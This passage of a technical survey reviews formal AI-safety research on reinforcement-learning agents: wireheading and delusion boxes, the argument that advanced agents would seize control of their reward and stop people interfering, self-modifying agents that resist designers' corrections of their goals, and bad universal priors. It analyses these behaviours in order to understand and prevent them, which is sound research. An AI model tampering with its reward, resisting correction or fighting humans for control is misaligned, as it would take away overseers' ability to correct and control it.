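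Hibbard's agents are also much closer to practical computing than AIXI. He replaced the universal mixture with the single most probable model from a finite family, so that a program could calculate the utility function, at least approximately. His paper, published in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, does not list safety among its keywords, but its purpose is closely related to safety, since Hibbard wanted future agents to observe the world accurately so that they would "pursue our intentions in building them".

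### Reward as evidence about a goal

Writing a utility function by hand is hard if the goal is vague or if the agent's model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Rewards avoid this difficulty because a person only has to indicate how satisfied they are. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) tried to combine the advantages of utility functions and rewards. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown true utility function instead of maximizing the reward itself.

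In the model, the agent takes a single action, which leads to a state s. A person with the true utility function u\* then gives an inner reward u\*(s). A delusion function, which is part of the state, may change this reward before the agent sees it as r. The agent has two sets of beliefs. B describes which states its actions lead to and which rewards it will see there. C gives the probability of each possible utility function, and so of each reward that an honest person would give in a state.

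Learning about utility is not enough to prevent wireheading, as a simplified chess example shows. The agent can either reach a neutral position or lose, and it can set its reward sensor to any value. It assigns probability 2/3 to the correct utility function, which scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to a perverse one, which scores a loss as +1. Both score the neutral position as 0. If the agent lost on purpose and fixed its sensor at 1, only the perverse function would fit the evidence. The agent would then be certain that losing was good, so it values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter prove that without further restrictions, their agent always assigns actions the same values as an ordinary reward-maximizer.

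They therefore allow only actions that keep the two sets of beliefs consistent. In every state that an allowed action might lead to, B and C must give the same probability to every reward:

B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every r.

This rules out the plan to lose and fix the sensor at 1, because in the lost position C assigns probability 1/3 to a reward of +1, while B assigns it probability 1 when the sensor is fixed. The agent can still lose without fixing the sensor, but that is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it chooses the neutral position.

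The constraint works because an allowed action cannot shift the agent's beliefs about utility in a direction that the agent can foresee. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but the mere decision to look should not. Wireheading resembles opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes. Their theorem states that under the constraint, the value of an action reduces to

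V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

summed over all states and utility functions. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

The designer does not have to list the actions that count as wireheading, but the theorem requires that B and C agree in every state where the sensor is honest and that at least one allowed action exist. To show that the agent also learns the true utility function, Everitt and Hutter assume that rewards are honest unless the agent deliberately corrupts them. An accident or another person's tampering could break this assumption. The constraint also permits harmless delusions. For example, the agent could swap +1 and −1 on its sensor while in the neutral position, because the reward there is 0.

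Agreement between B and C is probably the hardest requirement to meet. One approach is to find a few states in which the sensor is certainly accurate and calculate C from the rewards the agent expects there. Everitt and Hutter tested this in a toy model with 20 states, seven reward levels and ten possible utility functions. Two well-chosen states of this kind were enough to recover C. The ordinary reward-maximizer always chose a state in which a delusion gave it the top reward of 3. Under most settings, the constrained agent was allowed to choose only states without delusion. The designer could also start from C, but would then have to specify how each state might corrupt the reward. Anyone who could do that could build an agent that maximizes the inner reward directly.

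Some utility functions still cause problems because they assign value to delusion itself. The function "maximize the reward that the sensor shows" is consistent with every reward the agent could see, so no evidence counts against it. The agent's prior has to exclude such functions or give them little weight. Everitt and Hutter also proved a simple form of Hibbard's central idea, that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the state of the world outside its sensor. Hibbard told them privately, however, that his own functions were different in spirit.

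In 2016, the AGI conference accepted "Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning", which openly presented wireheading as a safety problem. Its first keyword is "AI safety", and its conclusion calls a theory for controlling superhuman systems crucial. The paper describes its results as a tentative starting point and leaves agents that act over many steps to future research. Its theorem does not require an uncomputable agent. The long version suggests universal priors for the agent's belief distributions B and C but does not show that they would be consistent.

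### Would an advanced agent find a delusion box?

The 2011 paper gives agents the box and examines which ones use it. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently capable agent would find an equivalent on its own. They imagine a device whose screen shows a number between 0 and 1 rating how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. Two explanations then fit all the agent's experience: reward is the number on the screen, or reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, it has learned that controlling the camera's view is enough to control its reward.

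The argument has six premises, most of which claim only that something is likely. The first is that an advanced agent can form hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human. For example, an agent without good hypotheses about the cause of depression would be unlikely to treat it better than a human therapist. Critics accept this premise but deny that an agent that understands its reward must want it. People can predict that a drug would feel wonderful and still refuse it, and Hibbard used the same comparison to defend model-based utility functions. A defender can reply with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a long series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each game and then pursue it. This shows that the agent must be able to pursue reward deliberately, but not that it will do so outside the games.

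The agent must also understand the benefits and drawbacks of learning and act rationally on them. Some designs might avoid this. For example, an agent that stays close to what a human would do, or assumes the worst about anything untested, might never try the sheet of paper. But an agent that closely imitates people may not be much more capable than they are, which would make it less attractive to developers.

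The argument also assumes that the agent doesn't start with a strong bias toward the explanation its designers intended. This premise looks weak for an agent that has only played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it and the memory cell that records the result. But an agent that works in the physical world needs a model of cameras and computers anyway, so the unintended explanation adds little complexity.

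The test must also be worth the agent's time. An agent that plans years ahead loses almost nothing by testing with a sheet of paper, but for one that cares only about the next few minutes, the time spent may outweigh any gain. An agent that stops learning after training could not use the result at all. Limiting an agent in either way rules out abilities that many developers would want.

The last two premises concern whether the agent would succeed. The first is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument could rule out. Cohen has proposed a design meant to provide such an argument, in which the agent and its human operator stay in a sealed room, and opening the room ends the period over which the agent collects reward. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any winnable game, including a contest with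 people over control of its reward. This is plausible for an agent far more capable than humans, but we can infer little from it about an agent that is only as capable as humans.

Even if all six premises hold, they establish only that the agent would interfere with its reward. Concluding that people would die requires the further claim that an agent that wants to keep its reward safe for as long as possible would stop people from interfering, and could always use more resources to make its position more secure. If each premise had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. They probably aren't independent, and many developers may build such agents, so this figure is only a warning against assuming that a conclusion is likely because each step is.

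The paper appeared in *AI Magazine*, a peer-reviewed publication of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and its safety aim is explicit. In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter warned that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agent. The paper's argument does not depend on AIXI or any other uncomputable agent. Because the argument is informal, reviewers judged whether its premises were plausible rather than whether a proof was correct.

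### AIXI with other utility functions

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) cites the 2022 argument about the danger of maximizing reward as a reason to define AIXI without that goal. Its version of AIXI maximizes the expected value of a utility function over entire histories of actions and observations, and the observations need not include rewards.

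The utility function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events far enough in the future have very little effect on it. Otherwise there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button eventually, but it would always do better to wait one more step.

Giving a utility to every history also requires deciding how to treat programs that stop producing output. In the theory of AIXI, this is usually treated as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter consider it equally natural to treat it as the agent's ignorance of what comes next, since the program makes no more predictions. Their value function under this interpretation assumes the worst continuation that the set of possible rewards allows.

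In one of their examples, the choice reverses the agent's behavior. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 50% chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If stopping means death, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth only 2/3. If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes that it will still receive the lowest possible reward, which is 1 per step in this example. Action 2 is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. When the lowest possible reward is 0, both interpretations give the same value, because the agent counts no reward after stopping in either case.

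This work provides definitions but does not solve wireheading. A utility function over histories can still depend only on the agent's observations, and an agent with such a function could have the same reason to use a delusion box as the 2011 goal-seeker. Designers would still have to choose a function that refers to the world behind the observations, as Hibbard proposed. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory. They give safety as a motive, calling the generalization "potentially important for AI alignment", but most of the paper concerns the mathematics of utility and incomplete predictions. Their agent uses the same universal mixture as AIXI, so it is uncomputable by definition, unlike the 2016 and 2022 agents.

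## Self-modification: agents that can rewrite their policy or goals

Self-modification is an action that changes the agent itself, either the policy by which it chooses actions or the utility function by which it evaluates the results. Wireheading changes only the agent's inputs. An agent that covers its reward camera with a sheet of paper is wireheading, while one that rewrites the code that determines how much it values each reward is modifying itself. A defense against one may fail against the other. Hibbard's model-based utility functions give an agent a reason not to fake its observations, but an agent that could rewrite its utility function might adopt one that assigns high utility to faked observations.

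### Moving the agent's code into its environment

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring presented a self-modifying relative of AIXI at the 2011 AGI conference, in *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*. At each step, the agent's program chooses both an action and the program that will run next. In Hibbard's description, the hardware that executes the programs cannot change, and the agent always adopts the program with the highest expected value. The environment can also read and overwrite the program, so the agent can die.

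Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that when environments have access to agents' code, no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. This is because, for any agent, there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives all other agents a reward of 1.

The 2012 paper moves the agent into its environment in stages, beginning with a self-modifying agent that has a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computation steps to choose each action. The definition of the best such agent is uncomputable, but the agent itself is an ordinary program that a real machine could run and that always answers in time.

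In the next stage, the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program actually runs. This agent can predict that people will update its code or give it new sensors, which AIXI cannot predict even in principle. Orseau gave a related example in a 2013 interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An ordinary agent can predict that a falling anvil will destroy its sensors and limbs and end its reward. But it models the process that chooses its actions as outside the world, so it cannot predict that the anvil will destroy that process too.

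In the last stage, the environment also does the agent's computing. Actions and observations disappear from the formula, which refers only to the contents π of the agent's part of memory at each step:

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces the next contents, γₜ is the discount weight, and u is the utility function. The programmers' only remaining choice is the initial contents π₁, which they set before the agent starts and which can be at most a fixed number of bits long.

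Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a particular pattern in the square, called its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and to achieve this the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and avoid the gliders. The utility function need not appear anywhere in the square, and the boundary between the agent and its environment may soon become unclear.

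Some readers objected that a theory about arbitrary blocks of memory leaves out what makes something an agent. Orseau replied that in the real world, a program that copies itself across many machines has no obvious boundary either. He answered the complaint that the framework is hard to use with "don't blame the framework, blame the real world". The difficulty is still a drawback, because a definition this general does not by itself predict what any particular agent will do.

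A companion paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), studies environments that can alter the agent's record of its history. In some of these, only an agent that acts randomly can be optimal. AIXI never needs to act randomly, because the theory assumes its memory is perfect. Orseau added in the interview that an agent would generally find it hard to notice such tampering.

Orseau and Ring offered space-time embedding as a more realistic definition of artificial intelligence. They warned that an agent may behave in very risky ways if it ignores outside changes to its memory or computing device, but their subject was how to measure intelligence.

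### Hibbard's non-modifying agent

In the paper that introduced model-based utility functions, Hibbard also asked whether an agent that had no use for the delusion box might rewrite its goals and then use it. He defined a self-modifying policy π as a rule that maps each history h to an action a′ and a successor policy π′. Its value is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′),

where γ is a constant discount between 0 and 1, and the last term averages over the observations that might follow the action. The formula judges everything that the successor does by the present utility function u.

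Hibbard's agent π\* always chooses the action and successor with the highest value. He proved that it always chooses itself as successor if the discount is constant, the environment cannot read or change the agent's program, and the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy is worth strictly more than keeping π\*. Then after at least one possible observation, the other policy must choose an action and successor worth more than the pair π\* would choose. But π\* by definition chooses the most valuable pair, so no such policy exists.

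The agent can still learn without changing its policy, because it already revises its beliefs using its history.

Under Hibbard's rule, the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, so it keeps its present policy when an alternative is equally valuable. He considered this reasonable because there is little point in the effort of changing for no gain. The proposition therefore shows that one optimal policy never modifies itself, but leaves open whether other optimal policies might.

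### Modifying a policy or a utility function

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from Steve Omohundro's informal argument, made at the 2008 AGI conference, that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goals because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. The paper was presented to the AGI conference explicitly as safety research. Its first keyword is "AI safety", and according to its acknowledgements, it grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local research meetings that MIRI supported.

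In the policy modification model, each action aₜ consists of an ordinary action in the world and the name of the policy πₜ₊₁ that will choose the next action. The names could be computer programs. Some policies cannot have names, because there are always more ways to assign policies to histories than there are policies. An agent avoids self-modification by naming its current policy again.

The definition covers more than editing source code. A Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock has changed its future policy. An ordinary learning algorithm doesn't change its policy when its behavior changes with experience, because a single fixed rule determines how it responds to every possible history.

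In the utility modification model, the second part of the action is a new utility function uₜ₊₁, and the agent's next policy is optimal for that function. A change of goals can produce any change in behavior, even though the agent doesn't choose its policy directly, because any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 whenever the latest action agrees with the policy.

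In both models, the agent can make any modification at any time, which exaggerates the danger. Neither its beliefs nor its utility functions depend directly on the modifications. Designers could instead penalize the agent for every modification, but this would also discourage harmless ones, such as a rewrite that lets it make the same decisions faster.

### Three ways to value the future

Whether an agent uses its freedom to modify itself depends on how it calculates the value of an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas:

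- Hedonistic: Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γ · V(π)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[uₜ + γ · V(π)]
- Realistic: Q = E[uₜ + γ · V(πₜ₊₁)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that its present policy π will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that any new policy it installs will choose its later actions.

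In the paper's main example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and its utility is the reward it receives, between 0 and 1 per step. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose honest play earns 0.6 per step and the discount is 0.9. A constant amount per step is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as much in total, so honest play is worth 6. After the change, every move would seem equally good to the agent, so suppose its play would earn only 0.1 per step by the original utility function. The table gives the value each agent assigns to the command, counted from the first move after it.

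| Agent | Utility function it applies | Policy it expects to follow | Value of the command | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Either | 10 | Becomes a survival agent |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6, the same as honest play | Damages itself |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 1 | Resists correction |

The hedonistic agent types the command. Theorem 14 of the paper generalizes this result by showing that a policy that always sets a hedonistic agent's utility to 1 is optimal. Such a policy scores 1 at every future step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can score more. The theorem still holds if the agent correctly predicts how its behavior will change, because it will judge that behavior by its new utility function.

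Once the hedonistic agent has changed its utility function, the only remaining threat to its utility is that someone might change the function back. In the worst case, the agent cares only about survival, like the deluded reward-seeker of 2011, and may be hard to stop. It could also become indifferent to being switched off. Everitt and colleagues do not work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

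The ignorant agent has no preference. It expects to keep playing as it does now, so it values the future at 6 with or without the command, although it would earn only 1 after typing it. Theorem 15 proves that an ignorant agent equally values any two policies that differ only in one modification after one history. The agent predicts the same actions in both cases, and its beliefs and utilities do not depend on the modification, so every term in the two sums is the same. Such an agent might wreck its own circuits by accident. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents are typically ignorant if their designers assume that actions cannot affect the agent itself, as is the case with AIXI.

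The realistic agent compares 1 with 6 and keeps playing chess. Theorem 16 states that if its initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function.

The proof is by induction on time steps. The first action is optimal by assumption. Suppose the agent has acted optimally up to some step, and consider a successor that would act badly after one particular percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, installing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than taking the same action and keeping the original policy. An agent acting optimally would therefore not install it, so the next action is also optimal, and the same argument applies to every later step.

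Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since its formula calculates exactly the quantity they use to measure performance. Their theorem also shows that good performance carries over from each policy to its successor, without any rule against self-modification.

### Why "all" is stronger than "some"

Hibbard's proposition and Theorem 16 both concern agents that judge the future realistically, but only Theorem 16 guarantees that every optimal policy is safe, however the agent breaks ties. If only one of many optimal policies were safe, a designer could build an optimal agent that follows an unsafe one.

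The weaker assurance, that some optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, may offer little protection, because it holds even for an agent that may ruin itself at any moment. The ignorant chess agent, for example, assigns the same optimal value to a policy that never types the command and to one that plays the same first move but types the command immediately. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Hibbard's result, which they say also holds for ignorant agents. Hibbard's tie-breaking rule would protect the chess agent, but the designer would have to ensure the agent followed it.

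The stronger theorem still allows a realistic agent to modify itself by replacing its program with one that makes equally good decisions. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent will not adopt a policy that serves its original goals less well.

### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues assume that the realistic agent knows exactly which policy each action will install. In practice, an agent would have to learn this, and if it underestimated the effects of a rewrite, it could make the ignorant agent's mistake. They call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

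The assumption is more plausible if the agent, like Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Orseau doubted that this was practical, because the machine has to search for a proof for every change it considers, which may take far too long.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied a similar agent in a model like Orseau and Ring's. They found that an agent whose method of reasoning about its successors is too powerful can become inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while an agent whose method is too weak cannot approve even obviously good ones. Theorem 16 avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can evaluate every policy correctly.

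The theorem also assumes that the initial policy is already optimal. If 0.6 per step is the best anyone can do at chess in the example, a rewrite cannot improve the agent's play and can at most make the agent faster. The usual reason to expect an AI system to rewrite itself is that it is not yet optimal, and the theorem does not cover such a system.

The guarantee is also restricted to histories that the agent's own choices produce. A successor may have terrible plans for situations that the agent would never bring about. Everitt and colleagues note that these plans should never affect its actual behavior. The plans could still matter if a fault made the agent take an action it had not chosen.

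The theorem also doesn't prevent wireheading. Suppose the chess agent can alter the program that runs the board to report a reward of 1 at every step. The agent's original utility function is the reward it receives, so a realistic agent values this plan at 10 and prefers it to honest play. It would stop playing chess without changing its goal. Everitt and Hutter address this problem separately in their companion paper on value reinforcement learning.

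The most serious difficulty is that designers may want to change the agent's goals. Suppose they discover that the reward in the chess program was wrong and write a better utility function, under which the agent would earn only 0.1 per step by the old standard. The realistic agent values this correction at 1, the same as the harmful command, and will resist it for the same reason. Safety researchers call an agent that accepts such changes corrigible. The 2016 models include no designers who could intervene, so this resistance is inferred from the agent's preferences, not proved by a theorem about a conflict over the agent's code. Orseau and Ring's 2012 framework, in which the environment can replace the agent's program, could represent such a conflict.

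A similar conflict can arise if the agent is supposed to learn its goals. If learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning, because its future self would otherwise pursue different goals. It may also remove any exploration its designers have added, since trying actions that seem worse usually lowers expected utility.

### When the agent is not perfectly rational

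Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined how much of Theorem 16 still holds if the agent makes small mistakes. They kept the 2016 model, including unlimited self-modification, and considered four imperfections. The agent may choose slightly inferior actions, or it may choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, have wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too heavily.

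Only the first imperfection can get worse with time. An agent is an ε-optimizer if its expected discounted value is at most ε below the best achievable. If a self-modifying agent is an ε-optimizer at the start, then by step t its latest policy may be worse than its initial policy by as much as

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

This bounds the expected loss from step t onward, without discounting for the steps already passed. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ · δ at the start, and the initial guarantee requires this to be at most ε, so later losses can be larger without violating the guarantee. The second term is everything the agent could have earned.

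With a discount of 0.9, the agent can earn at most 10, so an ε of 0.01 limits its initial error to a thousandth of that. The possible loss grows to about 0.1 by step 23, about 1 by step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. With a discount of 0.99 and the same ε, the possible loss takes more than 900 steps to reach its maximum.

Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this bound. In their construction, each policy in a long chain installs the next. For the numbers above, the first 66 policies choose an action worth 1, and all later ones choose an action worth 0. Measured from the first step, the lost value is 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or slightly less than 0.01, so the agent qualifies as nearly optimal although it earns nothing after step 66.

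A fixed policy could also play well for 66 steps and then play badly, if it only had to be nearly optimal at the start. Requiring it to be nearly optimal after every history would rule this out. The requirement does not help in the same way with a self-modifying agent. The agent's first policy would meet it, since reinstalling that policy at a later step would give another 66 good steps. But the agent replaces it with a slightly worse policy, then with one that is worse again, and never returns to the first.

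Agents that choose perfectly but have imperfect knowledge do not deteriorate like this. They are perfectly rational by their own standards, so Theorem 16 applies, and they will not install a successor they consider worse. If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the loss at any step is at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 out of 10 with the same numbers. If the agent's probabilities for the next percept are wrong by at most 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65.

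A loss that does not grow can still be large. If the designers discount by 0.99 and the agent by 0.9, the agent gives slightly more than half of its total weight to the next seven steps, so it would sacrifice everything after them for a gain now. According to the bound in the 2020 paper, the designers could lose about 87 of a possible 100 units of utility this way. The agent would be just as short-sighted if it could not modify itself.

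Setting ε to 0 in the first bound yields Theorem 16 with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues add that the theorem holds only "almost surely" (with probability 1), while the 2016 paper states it without exception. The difference disappears if every percept has positive probability after every history, as both papers assume, because any finite sequence of percepts that violated the theorem would then have positive probability.

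The bounds describe the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate so quickly, or at all. Someone who discounts the future as the agent does has no reason for concern, because the total loss by that measure is at most ε. The problem arises if designers care about the distant future and introduced the discount only to make planning easier. The analysis also does not include any way for people to correct the agent. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that know how unreliable they are, which might be more reluctant to rewrite themselves. In their model, this knowledge would not necessarily help, because the agent's reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same errors.

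## Bad universal priors: the 2015 COLT result

Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that AIXI, a perfectly rational agent that never changes its goals, can still behave terribly if it starts with bad beliefs. AIXI's definition requires a universal prior but leaves open the choice of universal Turing machine (UTM). For almost any policy, including a useless one, some choice of UTM makes the agent follow it.

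### Why a bad machine does little harm to prediction

Solomonoff's method of prediction, on which AIXI is based, tolerates a poor choice of UTM. When it predicts a binary sequence generated by some program, it makes at most a fixed multiple as many errors as there are bits in the shortest such program. Suppose that program takes 1,000 bits on one machine, and a second machine needs 200 extra bits to simulate the first. The shortest program on the second machine then takes at most 1,200 bits, so the limit on errors grows by at most a fifth. This limit doesn't depend on the length of the sequence.

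Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can have no such guarantee. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so it can correct its beliefs after every error, but an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took. If its prior wrongly leads it to expect disaster from some action, it will avoid that action and never discover the error.

*Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, but left open whether it would always succeed in simpler settings, such as predicting sequences or choosing among slot machines. Leike and Hutter's results show that AIXI is not guaranteed to succeed even in those settings unless the choice of UTM is restricted.

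### The indifference prior

The paper's simpler construction applies to an agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and lives for m steps. Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary machine U and build a new machine U′, on which every program begins with m extra bits, s₁ to sₘ. The new machine combines each action with the corresponding bit by "exclusive or" (XOR), which flips the action if the bit is 1 and leaves it alone if the bit is 0. It then runs the rest of the program, p, on the old machine:

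U′(s₁…sₘp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, (a₁ XOR s₁)…(aₜ XOR sₜ))

Suppose m = 1 and p gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and nothing for action 0. The new machine has two versions of p, one beginning with 0 and one with 1. They are equally long, so they have equal weight. Action 1 earns the reward in one version and action 0 earns it in the other, so each action is worth 1/2.

The same thing happens for every program and every step, because all 2ᵐ strings of extra bits have equal weight. Experience doesn't help the agent, since it can't use whether its first action was flipped to predict whether its second will be. Every policy is therefore optimal, and the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties. For more than two actions, Leike and Hutter replace XOR with addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock.

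They consider this machine unnatural, and nobody is likely to choose it by accident. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and it has to be designed for a particular lifetime. It also needs m extra bits to simulate the ordinary machine, or a million bits for an agent that lives a million steps.

### The dogmatic prior

A dogmatic prior makes the agent expect zero reward forever if it departs from a given policy. The policy π can be any computable one, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that produces the same percepts as the ordinary universal mixture ξ while the agent follows π. After the first departure, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call "hell". The new mixture is

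ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. The prior behind ξ′ is still universal, because ξ gives every environment in the class some weight, and multiplying that weight by ε/2 leaves it above zero. The policy has to be computable so that ν belongs to the class too.

Both ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π. The agent's probabilities therefore stay at 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

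For ε = 0.01, these probabilities are about 0.9901 and 0.0099. Suppose that ξ gives π an expected value of 0.30. Obeying is then worth 0.30, because ν and ξ agree about what happens to an obedient agent. Departing is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most

0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099.

The agent obeys. It makes the same comparison at every later step and keeps obeying as long as the expected value of π stays above 0.01. The proof for other values of ε is the same, because ε/(1 + ε) is always less than ε.

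A single nonzero reward after a departure would prove ν false. The agent accounts for the value of this discovery but considers the risk too great, so it will depart only when obeying is worth almost nothing. For example, if ξ values the best alternative at 0.8, departing is worth about 0.0079, so the agent will keep obeying at least until obedience is worth less than that.

This prior requires a much smaller change to the machine than the indifference prior does. According to a table in the paper, the bad machine needs at most −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, to simulate the good one. This bound is 7 bits for ε = 0.01, less than one character of ordinary text, and 20 bits for ε = 0.000001. The number of extra bits the good machine needs to simulate the bad one depends mainly on the description lengths of the good machine, the policy and ε, so it can also be small if the policy is simple.

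One proposed safeguard is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard reference machine, and be simulated by it, with few extra bits. This would exclude the indifference prior for any long-lived agent, but it might not exclude a dogmatic prior for a simple policy. Leike and Hutter also object that someone would still have to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller had earlier tried to define a natural UTM by looking for a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily they simulate one another, but he found that no such distribution exists.

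### How badly the agent can do

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. The policy earns an average of 1/3 per step, which is far above 0.01, so the agent keeps following it even though guessing at random would earn 1/2. An agent choosing among slot machines can likewise get stuck on any machine that pays something, however much better the others are.

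An agent that cares only about its next reward does succeed at predicting sequences, and Leike and Hutter comment that no threat of hell can deter it. It eventually learns to foresee when the policy is about to guess wrong. It then expects almost no reward from following the policy, so it tries the other guess, receives a reward and discovers that the threatened punishment does not come. An agent that looks further ahead keeps following the policy because it also counts the rewards from the policy's later correct guesses.

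If the agent has a finite lifetime, a dogmatic prior can enforce any policy, even an uncomputable one, because only finitely many actions matter. If it lives forever, discounting makes rewards after some step k negligible. A small enough ε keeps the agent following the policy until then, so its total value can be arbitrarily close to that policy's.

Leike's thesis adds a third example, the Gödel prior, which applies to AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on computation. AIXItl relies on an automated theorem prover to find good policies, and the Gödel prior stops AIXItl from taking any action.

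### Intelligence and optimality become relative

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of a policy by its average value across all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

The score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because one environment always gives a reward of 1 and another always gives 0. AIXI has the highest possible score if the agent and the test use the same UTM.

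If AIXI's prior and the Legg-Hutter intelligence test use different universal machines, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter show this by choosing a computable policy that does almost as badly as possible on the test and giving AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow that policy.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also shows what happens when the test changes and AIXI stays the same. In one environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to 1 forever. If the test gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99. The test's universal Turing machine can also be chosen so that a policy of doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

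Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from other policies. Suppose a rival does better than a policy π in some environment. The two policies must choose different actions after some history. Consider an environment that replays this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π there. A program can generate this environment even if π is uncomputable, because it has to store only one finite history and one action.

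The theorem depends on a class that includes such artificial environments. The results about intelligence are limited in a different way, because they show that bad machines exist but not that ordinary programming languages are bad. In *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter guessed that an ordinary language such as C++ would avoid the problem but admitted that nobody knew.

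Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory" that depends on the choice of UTM, though they allowed that it might still serve as a gold standard for AI. But a year later, Leike wrote in his thesis that the results "dispel" AIXI's status as the gold standard for reinforcement learning.

### What AIXI still learns

AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behavior even with a dogmatic prior. Hutter proved in 2005 that the value AIXI expects from its policy converges with probability 1 to the value it receives, because environments that mispredict what the agent sees lose posterior weight.

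The theorem covers only the path the agent takes. The obedient agent in the example may be exactly right that it will earn 0.30 but completely wrong that it would otherwise earn 0. Checking its predictions against its experience would reveal no error. This also makes the bounds on self-modifying agents with slightly wrong beliefs less reassuring, because those bounds assume the agent is nearly right about actions it has not tried.

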